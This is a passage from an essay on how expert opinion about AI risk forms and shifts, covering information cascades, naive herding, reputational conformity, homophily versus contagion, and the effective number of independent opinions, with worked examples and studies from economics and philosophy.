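People who underreact to news take in only part of it at first and the rest in later revisions, so their estimates drift in one direction. People who follow fashion move with the opinion around them and go back when it changes. The two invented experts below both start at 5 percent and finish at 30 percent.

| | Successive estimates | Movement |
|---|---|---|
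| **Steady drift** | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30% | 0.0125 |
| **Swings** | 5, 25, 10, 30, 15, 30% | 0.1475 |

The second expert's movement is almost twelve times the first's, although a survey taken only at the beginning and the end would show no difference between them. Someone who had noticed the first expert's pattern could have predicted each rise from the one before, which suggests the expert should have made a larger revision at the start. The second expert twice rose by 20 points and then fell by 15, which suggests the expert was reacting to news or moods that didn't last.

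Both readings can be wrong. A rational person can have a run of surprises in the same direction, or can be in the position of Carlsmith's boater. A fashion that spreads slowly also produces a steady drift until it peaks. Swings can be noise instead of fashion, because the numbers people state depend on which considerations they happen to have in mind. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, one forecaster placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at the numbers again and, without any news in between, decided their views were close to Lifland's.

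One person may also overreact to some evidence and underreact to other evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people clues of 16 different strengths about which of two possibilities was true. People made too much of weak clues and too little of strong ones, and treated the very weakest as if they were twice as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at clues that point the right way 64 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Prices in betting and stock-option markets similarly moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news meant little, and too little near the end.

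Most AI news is weak evidence about a distant outcome, so we should expect experts to overreact to individual product launches and underreact to the occasional informative result. If so, the swings in public opinion after each new model and Carlsmith's slow underreaction could both be real.

#### Tests from economics

Economists have long checked professional forecasts for the same faults. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), William Nordhaus looked at repeated forecasts of a fixed event, such as next year's economic growth. If forecasters use all the information they have, each revision should be uncorrelated with the previous one. He found that successive revisions tended to go in the same direction, so forecasters were absorbing news too slowly. A negative correlation would have suggested overreaction or noise.

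Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko, in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), also used the outcomes. They estimated

outcome − average forecast = a + b × (latest revision of the average forecast).

If b is zero, the latest revision does not help predict the remaining error. If b is 0.5, then after forecasters raise their average by one point, the outcome tends to be half a point higher than the new average, so they should have raised it by 1.5. For American professional forecasters of inflation, b was clearly positive.

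A positive b can arise even when every forecaster is rational. If each forecaster sees a different part of the evidence and responds to it correctly, the average forecast will still lag behind what the group knows collectively. Slow movement in the average opinion of AI researchers could have the same cause.

Nordhaus's test doesn't require knowing the outcome, which is an advantage when the subject is extinction. But it needs many revisions at sensible intervals, and few AI experts have published even ten comparable estimates of extinction risk. It can also easily miss a real problem. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of people who underreacted, with 100 series in each set, a test of correlation between successive revisions detected the underreaction 14 percent of the time. Their movement test detected it 63 percent of the time.

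The Coibion and Gorodnichenko test can't be run on forecasts of extinction, because it needs many forecasts whose outcomes are known. An outsider could run it on shorter-term forecasts, such as those of benchmark scores or company revenues, provided the same people forecast each outcome more than once before it was known. That would show whether a group of experts tends to lag behind the evidence on AI progress. This is the part of the question where Carlsmith's explanation is easiest to distinguish from a simple change of fashion.

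## How imitation can turn a whole community

Experts who follow the opinion around them do little harm if that opinion reflects other people's own judgment, but the harm grows when most of the people they follow are also following someone. Two economics papers showed in 1992 that this can happen even among perfectly rational people who care only about being right. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, described information cascades, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and follow those who chose before them. Abhijit Banerjee independently reached a similar conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*.

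### A cascade, person by person

Suppose a danger is equally likely to be serious or not, and experts announce one after another whether they are worried or calm. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70 percent of the time. They hear all the earlier announcements but never see the evidence behind them. An expert who finds the two answers equally likely tosses a coin. In this example, the danger is serious.

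Ana speaks first and has only her own evidence, so she says "worried" with probability 0.7. Ben can work out from her announcement what her evidence was. If his evidence agrees with hers, he says the same as she did. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses the coin. After Ben has spoken, there are three possibilities:

- Both are worried, with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595.
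- Both are calm, with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195.
- They disagree, with probability 0.21.

Suppose both are worried but Chloe's evidence suggests that the danger isn't serious. Two worried announcements are about 3.05 times as probable if the danger is serious as if it isn't (0.595 / 0.195). Her own evidence favors the other answer by 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. The odds are therefore 1.31 to 1 that the danger is serious, a probability of 57 percent, and she says "worried". She would have said so whatever her evidence was, so Dev, who speaks next, learns nothing from her. He is in the same position she was in and also says "worried" whatever his evidence is, as does everyone after him.

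If Ana and Ben disagree, their announcements cancel out and Chloe is in the same position Ana was. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,500. The chance that a cascade is wrong is 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about a quarter, however many people join it.

The table compares a cascade with a majority vote among experts who haven't heard one another.

| How often each expert's evidence is right | One expert alone is wrong | A cascade is wrong | Majority of 3 independent experts is wrong | Majority of 11 independent experts is wrong |
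|---|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 40% | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| **70%** | 30% | 25% | 22% | 8% |
| **80%** | 20% | 14% | 10% | 1% |
| **90%** | 10% | 6% | 3% | 0.03% |

In every row, three independent experts do better than a cascade of any length, so even a thousand people in a cascade count as fewer than three independent opinions. None of them made a mistake, and Chloe was more likely to be right by following than by trusting her own evidence. But because she followed, no one after her could learn from that evidence.

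Small differences in expertise can make this worse. Suppose Ana's evidence is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 percent of the time. Ben now has no reason to toss a coin, because her evidence always outweighs his. Everyone copies Ana, and the whole community is wrong 29 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. Bikhchandani and colleagues think it plausible that the best-informed person will often go first, because that person gains least from waiting, but they admit that a first speaker who decides everything is often unrealistic. Still, the result is a reason to look closely at the earliest prominent converts, such as Hinton and Bengio in 2023, because later announcements may add little to theirs.

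### Why cascades break easily

A cascade rests on the evidence of its first one or two members, so a little contrary evidence can stop it. Suppose a laboratory publishes a reassuring report that everyone knows to be right only 57 percent of the time, which makes it weaker than any single expert's private evidence. Chloe's odds were just 1.31 to 1, so the report would push them slightly below even. She and everyone after her would go back to using their own evidence, even if a million people had already joined the cascade.

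A consensus built on pooled evidence is much harder to overturn. If eleven experts all say they are worried without having heard one another, the odds that the danger is serious are about 11,000 to 1. A contrary report from a source that is right 65 percent of the time would lower them to about 6,000 to 1. In a cascade of eleven people, the same report would lower the odds from about 3 to 1 to 1.6 to 1. Someone who hears only the eleven announcements can't tell which of the two communities they came from.

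Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a village in New Mexico. A new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old variety, and the share of the 84 growers who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3 percent because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse. Some growers may have copied their neighbors, both when they adopted the corn and when they dropped it. But people who had eaten the corn also had new evidence, so the reversal could be ordinary learning.

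Regular public evidence makes a lasting mistake less likely. With private evidence that is right 75 percent of the time, a community of a thousand ends up in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time. This rises to 86 percent if an average of one equally reliable piece of evidence becomes public along the way, and to 98 percent if an average of ten do.

AI researchers see public evidence of what new models can do almost every month, so a mistaken cascade about the pace of progress probably wouldn't last long. They get much less direct evidence about whether very capable AI would cause a catastrophe, so a mistaken cascade on that question, towards either calm or alarm, could last for years.

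### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the classic test in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose one of two urns at random. One held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. Students took turns privately drawing a ball, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from, so each heard the earlier guesses. A correct guess earned two dollars. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses made it rational to ignore one's own ball. Hung and Plott replicated the experiment in *Information Cascades* (2001) and also observed substantial cascades when they rewarded participants for agreeing with one another.

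Later work suggests that people are more reluctant to follow others than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 such experiments and calculated which choice would have earned more in each situation. When following others would have paid more, people still followed their own signal more than half the time. The average participant gave up their own signal only when the odds against it were more than 2 to 1, whereas a rational person would do so at anything above even odds.

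Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found that Weizsäcker had overstated the problem. He had estimated the reliability of the signals from the actual draws, although the participants had been told the true figure. In the new analysis, which used the true values and a slightly different collection of about 30,000 decisions, people followed others 60 percent of the time when it paid to, compared with 44 percent in the original. The odds at which they gave up their own signal fell to about 1.6 to 1. When it paid to stick with their own signal, they did so 92 percent of the time.

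These results weaken the claim that experts who agree must be herding. If people are generally reluctant to give up their own evidence, an outsider should start out thinking it less likely that a reversal was a pure cascade. Reluctance also makes the cascades that do form more likely to be right, because someone who sticks with their own evidence against the crowd reveals it to everyone who comes later.

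But most of these participants had weak signals, and experts are supposed to have strong ones. *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018) tested what happens when some participants have better evidence than others. Seven participants guessed in public, using signals that were right two-thirds of the time. Eight others saw those guesses before guessing in private. Some of the eight had signals that were right 86 percent of the time, or odds of about 6 to 1. A run of identical public guesses, however long, contained the evidence of at most two of the weaker signals, or odds of about 4 to 1. Participants with the 86 percent signals should therefore always have followed them.

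When the contrary public guesses outnumbered the others by four or more, the average participant with an excellent signal followed the crowd. These participants would have done better without seeing the guesses. Those with the poorest signals made the opposite mistake and relied too much on their own signals. In the eight-person groups, about a third of members tended to follow the crowd too readily, another third tended to resist it too strongly, and the rest learned from it successfully.

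A researcher with unusually good evidence about AI may therefore be under more pressure from a large, visible majority than the earlier experiments implied. But neither kind of experiment involved careers or long-standing beliefs, so the results are only a rough guide to how experts behave.

### Counting one opinion many times

In the cascade model, people are rational and know when others are copying, so they don't count copied choices as new evidence. If both answers start out equally likely, a rational person can be at least 99 percent sure of the wrong one no more than about 1 percent of the time. The model can therefore explain crowds that are often wrong or crowds that are very confident, but not crowds that are often very confident and wrong.

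Eyster and Rabin (2010) showed how a more realistic error could produce such crowds. They assumed that people treat everyone's choice as if it reflected only that person's private evidence. When a hundred people go to the same restaurant one after another, a rational observer knows that only the first couple of choices were informative, but someone making this error counts a hundred separate recommendations.

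The error compounds quickly. Suppose each person publishes an exact probability after reading all the earlier ones. The second person correctly combines their evidence with the first person's. The third counts the first person's evidence twice, once directly and once through the second person. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth 256 times. If the early evidence is misleading, later evidence may never outweigh it. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, naive crowds became completely confident in the wrong answer about 11 percent of the time, in conditions where rational people would eventually have found the right one.

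Publishing precise estimates of AI risk doesn't protect a community from imitation if its members forget how much those estimates depend on one another. Naive followers, who treat each estimate as independent evidence, also violate the martingale property, the rule that a rational person's estimates shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. Their estimates tend to keep rising if they are above 50 percent and keep falling if they are below it, because they keep counting the same early evidence again. An outsider looking at one person's estimates could easily mistake this for someone absorbing real news too slowly.

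#### An experiment with sums

In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (2018), Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker tested for this error using simple arithmetic. Each participant privately saw a number and had to estimate the sum of all the numbers seen so far, including their own. When participants went one at a time, they only needed to add their number to the previous person's answer, and 75 percent did. On average, they earned 76 percent of the maximum, slightly more than the 71 percent they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

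Participants did much worse when four people answered at once. Suppose the first four numbers add up to 10. Each of the next four people should answer 10 plus their own number. Someone in the third round who adds up those four answers will count the original 10 four times, so they need to subtract 30. Participants subtracted the repeats in only 35 percent of the clearest cases. Most games ended with answers about ten times as far from zero as they should have been, and participants would have earned substantially more by ignoring the others.

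AI opinion often forms in this second way. Many experts, forecasters and journalists respond to an event at about the same time, after reading one another's responses to the previous event. Correcting for this influence can reverse what an opinion implies. Eyster and colleagues give the example of financial analysts who read each other's reports every day. If yesterday's reports were all very positive, a mildly positive one today is bad news. Similarly, if an expert has read twenty very alarmed colleagues and ends up only mildly worried, that expert's own evidence was probably reassuring.

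These findings would be consistent with Weizsäcker's if people give too little weight to a few informative choices and too much to many repeated ones. Eyster and Rabin argue that how people weigh early opinions against later ones matters more in the long run than how they weigh their own evidence against everyone else's.

### Reputation and publicity

People may also follow others to protect their reputation. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein considered managers whose employers are trying to judge their ability. Able managers tend to receive similar information because it reflects the same facts, while less able ones receive noise, so agreeing with a colleague looks like a sign of ability. If both turn out to be wrong, the employer may blame bad luck, but a manager who was wrong alone looks incompetent. A manager may therefore ignore good private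 information and copy whoever went first.

An AI researcher might do the same with a forecast. Someone who predicted in 2022 that powerful AI was decades away could, if wrong, point out later that most of the field had agreed, while someone who wrongly warned of imminent catastrophe would have had fewer people to share the blame with. After alarm becomes common, sounding alarmed may become the safer position. This overlaps with repositioning, because researchers who copy colleagues to protect their reputations may not have changed their beliefs.

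Concern for reputation can also push experts away from the consensus. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Wisdom Of Others*, suggests that copying others makes people look as if they lack confidence in their own analysis. In a field that rewards originality, some experts may therefore disagree with the consensus more than their evidence justifies. An outsider needs to know whether a community rewards agreement or originality before concluding that reputation explains its consensus.

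*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, 1999) describes a process that needs even less private evidence. People often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When people talk about a danger, others find it easier to imagine, judge it more likely and talk about it too. Doubters may keep quiet because they don't want to seem ignorant or callous (a form of preference falsification), which makes the agreement look wider than it is. Activists and politicians can start a cascade on purpose by publicizing a vivid case.

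One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples was Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a buried chemical dump. In 1978 it drew intense national coverage, and the authorities moved hundreds of families away. Kuran and Sunstein argued that public alarm had grown well beyond the scientific evidence of harm. The process can also run in reverse, since people easily overlook a real danger when nobody is talking about it and no vivid example exists.

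People could easily make both errors about human extinction. No expert has seen it happen, so even experts may judge its likelihood by how easily they can imagine it. A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* makes the danger much easier to imagine, which could lead readers to overestimate it. It could also correct an earlier failure to take an abstract possibility seriously, as Carlsmith's argument about predictable worry suggests. An outsider has to look at the evidence behind the scenario to find out which happened.

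### Researchers can publish their reasons

In the basic cascade model, people see only what others choose. Researchers can also publish data, code and arguments, which changes the result. If Chloe published her reassuring evidence while saying she was worried overall, Dev could take that evidence into account. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when everyone's evidence is visible, a long enough run of contrary evidence will change what people do. Even publishing a precise probability can be enough, because rational readers can learn something about a person's evidence from a small difference between that person's estimate and the previous one.

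The model therefore fits some expressions of opinion about AI better than others. It fits a technical paper less well because the paper gives readers evidence to check. A signature on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement is closer to the model, in which people see others' choices without the reasons behind them. A numerical estimate falls in between, although rounding hides the small differences that would be most informative.

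Reasons also help only the people who read and understand them. *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2019) emphasizes how much human knowledge depends on other people's testimony. Researchers rely on it too, outside their own specialty. An expert in computer vision who hears that several respected colleagues now fear losing control of AI may reasonably take their word for it. If many people do this, a cascade can form even though the evidence is freely available.

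Unlike the experts in the model, real experts can also speak more than once and choose when to speak. An early convert can take back a mistake. But people may also wait for others to speak first, and then the community learns less from its most cautious members.

#### How conformity affects the evidence

Conformity can also change what researchers study. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2019) models scientists who repeatedly choose between two actions, such as two medical treatments, and share the results with their neighbors in a network. The scientists know how well one action works but must try the other to learn whether it is better. They update their beliefs rationally on the results they see, but also prefer to do what their neighbors do.

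A scientist in this model may believe that the unfamiliar action is better and still avoid it because nobody nearby is using it. The community then gets no new data about that action, so even scientists who would respond perfectly to evidence stay mistaken. In general, conformity made it harder for the group to reach an accurate consensus. Communities could also split permanently into groups that held different beliefs and acted differently. The results depended on who was connected to whom.

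Weatherall and O'Connor use the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, to introduce the problem. In 1847 he began requiring student doctors to wash their hands before delivering babies, and deaths from childbed fever in his clinic fell sharply. But many of his colleagues carried on as before. A doctor who wouldn't try handwashing because respected colleagues didn't do it never saw how well it worked.

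AI researchers could have a similar problem in either direction. If most of them consider loss of control a silly worry, few will run experiments that might reveal it, and the lack of alarming results will seem to justify their calm. If the worry becomes fashionable, many more people will look for dangerous behavior and some will find it, so a rise in alarming results may partly reflect the larger number of people looking. A more informative measure is how often the behavior appeared in tests that researchers ran the same way before and after opinion changed.

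Zollman (2010), in *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, found that conformity makes groups more reliable in some circumstances, and that some ways of reducing it don't help even when it is doing harm. So an outsider who finds that experts influenced one another still has to ask whether the influence spread good evidence or hid it.

### Fragility as a sign of a cascade

If a community of experts abandons a long-held position after a minor report, probably few of them had strong independent evidence for it. The position probably had more evidence behind it if they held it through several contrary reports and gave it up only after a decisive result.

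This clue is mainly evidence about the view that experts *gave up*. If AI researchers had been calm for years and became alarmed after one unremarkable product release, their earlier calm would deserve less weight. But their alarm might be just as poorly grounded, since the community could have moved from one cascade into another. An outsider would need separate evidence about the new view, such as whether researchers still hold it after the next piece of reassuring news.

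The speed with which AI timelines shortened again in the winter of 2025–26 is only weak evidence of a cascade. One would expect a quick reversal if the longer timelines had rested on little evidence. But that winter's new models and measurements were significant, and a consensus based on pooled evidence might also have moved in response.

An outsider should treat fragility as a sign that a consensus was shallow, but shouldn't assume that a stubborn consensus is well founded. Naive followers become more confident as they count the same opinions more than once, and people protecting their reputations may keep a position for as long as their colleagues do. Both kinds of agreement can survive contrary news that would have broken a rational cascade.

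## Separating imitation from shared evidence

Experts who know one another often change their minds at about the same time. Some may be copying others, but they may also be similar people who react to news in similar ways, or they may all have seen the same result. The cascade model doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because imitation is one of its assumptions.

### The identification problem

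*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) called this the reflection problem. In a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. An observer who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or both respond to something else. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because all three explanations predict the same movements.

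A simplified version of Manski's model shows why. Suppose each expert's concern about AI, on a scale from 0 to 100, is the sum of a contribution from their own evidence and a fraction b of the group's average concern. Averaging over the group gives

average concern = average contribution from evidence / (1 − b).

The experts' average concern alone can't show how much they imitate one another. An average of 40 could mean that they have evidence worth 40 points and ignore one another (b = 0), or that they have evidence worth 20 points and add half of their colleagues' average (b = 0.5).

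Data on individuals can help only if the researcher already knows whom each expert listens to. Manski found that behavior alone doesn't reveal this. Without that knowledge, someone studying AI researchers could group them by employer, then by specialty, then by whom they follow online, until one grouping seemed to show influence.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might say yes because Joey inspires him. He might also say yes because he and Joey became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because they are both on a bridge that is collapsing. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences him.

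Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Suppose two AI researchers became friends years ago because both take speculative arguments seriously. One becomes alarmed in March and the other in May, after each has tried the same new model. The first change predicts the second even if they never discussed it. Adjusting for their age, employer and earlier opinions doesn't distinguish this from imitation if nobody measured the trait that brought them together.

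The direction of attention doesn't prove influence either. Junior researchers who follow a famous scientist may change their views after the scientist does, while the scientist doesn't change after them. Shalizi and Thomas found this kind of asymmetry in a simulated network where nobody influenced anyone. It can arise when the people whom others watch differ systematically from the people watching them, as famous scientists surely do.

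An experiment or measurements of the relevant traits would avoid the problem, but researchers can seldom collect enough data on those traits, according to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017). Researchers can also look for people who resemble the expert's friends but have no contact with the expert. If these people's opinions predict the expert's almost as well as the friends' opinions do, influence can explain little of the agreement between the expert and the friends.

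### Doctors and tetracycline

A famous study of doctors shows how easily shared exposure can be mistaken for imitation. In the mid-1950s, sociologists studied how doctors in four small Illinois cities adopted tetracycline, a new antibiotic. They used prescription records to date each doctor's first use and asked doctors which colleagues they turned to for advice and discussion. The study, published as *Medical Innovation* by James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel (1966), became a standard example of social contagion. Burt reanalyzed the data in *Social Contagion and Innovation* (1987) and concluded that contagion was not the dominant factor, but still tried to identify the form it took.

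*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) accounted for marketing, which the earlier analyses had left out. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States during the first year. It also advertised heavily in medical journals and sent salespeople to doctors' offices. "We swamped them with Achromycin," one salesman said, using Lederle's brand name. The number of doctors who had adopted the drug and the total advertising doctors had seen grew at the same time, so either could seem to be the cause of further adoption.

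Van den Bulte and Lilien counted advertising pages in three leading journals and assumed that the effect of each month's advertising faded by a quarter every month after. They estimated the monthly chance of adoption for 121 doctors over 17 months. The table compares a doctor whose relevant colleagues had all adopted with one whose relevant colleagues had not. An odds ratio of 2 means the first doctor's odds of adopting were twice the second's. "Rivals" are doctors with similar professional contacts, whom a doctor might copy to avoid losing standing.

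| Colleagues considered | Odds ratio without advertising in the model | Odds ratio with advertising in the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Advisers and discussion partners** | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| **Advisers and discussion partners, Burt's measure** | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| **Rivals** | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| **Rivals, Burt's measure** | 2.2 | 1.0 |

None of the ratios in the last column differs from 1 by more than chance could explain. The advertising measure was the same for every doctor in a given month, so it accounted for changes over time and left only differences between doctors in the same month to compare. In those comparisons, doctors whose colleagues had adopted were not detectably more likely to adopt.

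The doctors may still have influenced one another. A ratio of 1.7 would matter if it were real, and Van den Bulte and Lilien concede that their method could miss subtle influence. Advertising may make doctors aware of a drug while colleagues persuade them to use it, and the analysis didn't separate those stages. The doctors' own accounts partly support this. Asked what had first influenced them, 57 percent credited salespeople and 7 percent colleagues, but colleagues were the most common *final* source of information, at 28 percent. A later study of doctors in Manhattan, *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, found contagion after controlling for marketing.

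AI researchers also read the same papers and try the same models, often within days of release. Their concern may therefore rise after a major release without imitation, just as people in Max Weber's example open their umbrellas when a shower starts without copying each other. The comparison used for the doctors would help here too. It would show whether, in the month after a release, researchers whose close colleagues had already become alarmed changed their views more than similar researchers whose colleagues were still calm.

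The tetracycline result doesn't make imitation among AI researchers unlikely. Tetracycline resembled drugs that doctors already used, and they could see within days whether it worked, so they had little need for colleagues' opinions. AI researchers can't test a belief about extinction that way, so they have more reason to rely on one another.

### The shape of the adoption curve

The speed at which a view spreads may help distinguish imitation from shared evidence, even without records of individual relationships. In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (2009), Young worked out the curves that different processes of spread can produce, allowing people to differ in almost any way.

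| Process | When a person adopts | Possible shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | After their own time lag, regardless of others | Fastest at the start, then steadily slower |
| **Contagion** | After contact with someone who has adopted, or with an outside source | May accelerate at first, but never after half have adopted |
| **Social influence** | Once a large enough share of the group has adopted | May accelerate sharply, even after the halfway point, or stall partway |
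| **Social learning** | Once earlier adopters' results look good enough | May also accelerate after the halfway point |

If p is the share of people who have adopted, the simplest contagion model is

rate of new adoption = (λp + γ)(1 − p),

where λ is the strength of influence from adopters and γ the strength of outside sources. Dividing the rate by p(1 − p) gives λ + γ/p, which falls as p rises. Young proved that this ratio still falls when λ and γ vary from person to person, so a rising ratio rules out pure contagion.

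Suppose 20 of 100 experts are concerned about AI and 8 more become concerned the next month. That is 10 percent of the 80 who weren't concerned, and dividing this rate by the share who already were gives 0.10 / 0.2, or 0.5. Later, 60 are concerned and 16 more become concerned in a month, which is 40 percent of the remaining 40. The ratio is now 0.40 / 0.6, or about 0.67. Pure contagion wouldn't produce this increase, but it could occur if many experts were waiting until most of their colleagues were concerned.

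Social learning, in Young's sense, requires people to see how well adopting something worked out for others. That could explain how AI coding tools spread among researchers, who can see whether a colleague's work improves. It doesn't explain well how fear of extinction spreads, because adopting that belief has no result that others can see.

An S-shaped curve alone is weak evidence of imitation. Van den Bulte and Lilien note that when a product's price falls steadily and people differ in what they will pay, sales can follow an S-curve without buyers influencing each other. Similarly, if AI improves steadily and each expert becomes alarmed at a different level of capability, the number of alarmed experts can follow an S-curve even if they never talk to each other.

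To use Young's method on AI opinion, researchers would need to ask a fixed group the same question every month or so, beginning while few members held the view. The AI Impacts surveys are more than a year apart and sample different people, and even a monthly panel is of little use if it seldom repeats a question. Dated signatures on open letters are more frequent, but people may sign long after they form the belief. Young's models also assume that nobody who adopts the view later drops it and that outside influence stays constant. AI timelines have moved in both directions, and one impressive release could make adoption accelerate after the halfway point without any social influence. Young says the method is no substitute for good data on individuals.

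### The effective number of opinions

An outsider who can't tell why experts agree can still ask how much their agreement is worth. The effective number of opinions is how many independent opinions would carry the same information as a larger set of correlated ones. Suppose n experts make estimates whose errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r. If σ² is the variance of one expert's error, the variance of the error in their average is

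σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

For m independent experts it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, m is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **0.05** | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| **0.1** | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| **0.3** | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
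| **0.6** | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between experts' opinions is r, the effective number of independent opinions can't exceed 1/r, however many experts join. At a correlation of 0.3, increasing the group from 10 to 100 experts adds little more than half an independent opinion, and the next 900 experts add less than a tenth of an opinion.

Asking different kinds of people therefore helps more than asking more people. Suppose, for illustration, that experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5 within an AI company and 0.1 between companies. A hundred experts from one company would be worth about 2 independent opinions, while five experts, each from a different company, would be worth about 3.6.

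In the formula, r is the correlation between experts' *errors*. Strong agreement in a survey doesn't reveal r, because the experts may all be correct and have no errors to correlate. Estimating r requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Forecasters of AI progress have often missed in the same direction, which suggests that r is positive for that subject. Nobody can estimate r this way for extinction, and using a figure from benchmark forecasts would be a guess.

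Copying and shared evidence can both make experts' errors correlated. If a hundred experts separately read the same flawed paper, they may all make the same mistake without having spoken to one another. The formula treats them the same as a hundred people who copied one colleague. So an outsider who only wants to avoid overcounting doesn't need to distinguish copying from shared evidence. They would need to do so to decide whether to check the paper or the colleague's judgment next.

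### Goldman and the replies

Philosophers have argued about whether an expert who follows another expert adds any evidence. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower would agree with the guru whether the claim was true or false, so the likelihood ratio of that agreement is 1, and even a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's word. A second expert's agreement counts only if that expert was more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. Someone who hears a claim from a colleague and examines it critically meets this condition without being completely independent.

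David Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that people choose whom to follow. An expert may be good at recognizing reliable colleagues, so their decision to defer to one is evidence that the colleague is reliable. Jennifer Lackey argued in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that a person can depend on a source and still take responsibility for the belief by watching for signs that the source is wrong. She also pointed to research teams, whose members rely on one another because each has contributed a different part of the evidence.

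These replies are strongest against the idea that dependent opinions are worthless, and Goldman's condition can allow for much of what they describe. Suppose a careful follower accepts a colleague's claim 95 percent of the time if it is true and 80 percent of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio of the follower's agreement is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. If ten such followers make different checks and all agree, their combined ratio is about 5.6. If all ten make the same check, they accept or reject the claim together, and the ratio is still about 1.2.

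When colleagues endorse a well-known researcher's warning about AI, it helps to know what they did before endorsing it. A colleague who reran an experiment or looked for a flaw in the argument adds more evidence than one who trusted the researcher's reputation. But an endorsement based on trust still adds a little evidence if the colleague has often refused to endorse the same researcher's other claims.

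### Separating the source from the content

Experiments can measure deference directly by changing only the name attached to a statement. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists. Each participant saw a statement randomly attributed to a mainstream economist, a less mainstream one or no one. Participants agreed less when the mainstream name was missing or replaced, although 82 percent said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

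Random assignment controls for both homophily and shared evidence, because the groups differ only in the name they see. But a response to a name isn't necessarily a bias, since a reader with little time may reasonably assume that a respected economist checked the claim. Javdani and Chang argue against this explanation, partly because economists were no less confident in their answers when they saw no name.

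Researchers could run the same experiment with an argument about losing control of AI, attributing it at random to Geoffrey Hinton, to Yann LeCun or to nobody. The argument would have to be one that either man could plausibly have made and that participants wouldn't recognize. A large effect would show that AI experts defer to famous names today. It wouldn't show that deference caused an earlier reversal, because people who defer when judging a sentence they read in ten seconds may still think for themselves about a question they have studied for years.

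Another method is to ask experts what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues did this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of 480 people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language software. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Only 17 percent of respondents agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average they had predicted that 47 percent would agree.

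Mistakes like this could help separate imitation from shared evidence. If researchers later moved towards a majority that had never existed, they could hardly have been responding to the evidence behind that majority's view. But the later rise of large language models gave researchers good independent reasons to believe in scaling, so a move towards that view might not be imitation. A better design would tell a random half of the respondents what their colleagues really think and ask everyone for their own views again some months later. Any extra change in the informed half would be due to learning colleagues' opinions.

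That design still wouldn't show whether people follow colleagues to learn from them or to fit in. *Distinguishing among Mechanisms of Social Contagion in New Product Adoption* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Choi, 2011) develops a framework for studying this distinction.

### When knowledge best explains a consensus

Most outsiders can't run experiments on AI researchers, but they can look at who agrees and on what grounds. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, proposes accepting a consensus when shared knowledge explains it better than luck, bias or convenience would. He gives three conditions, which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

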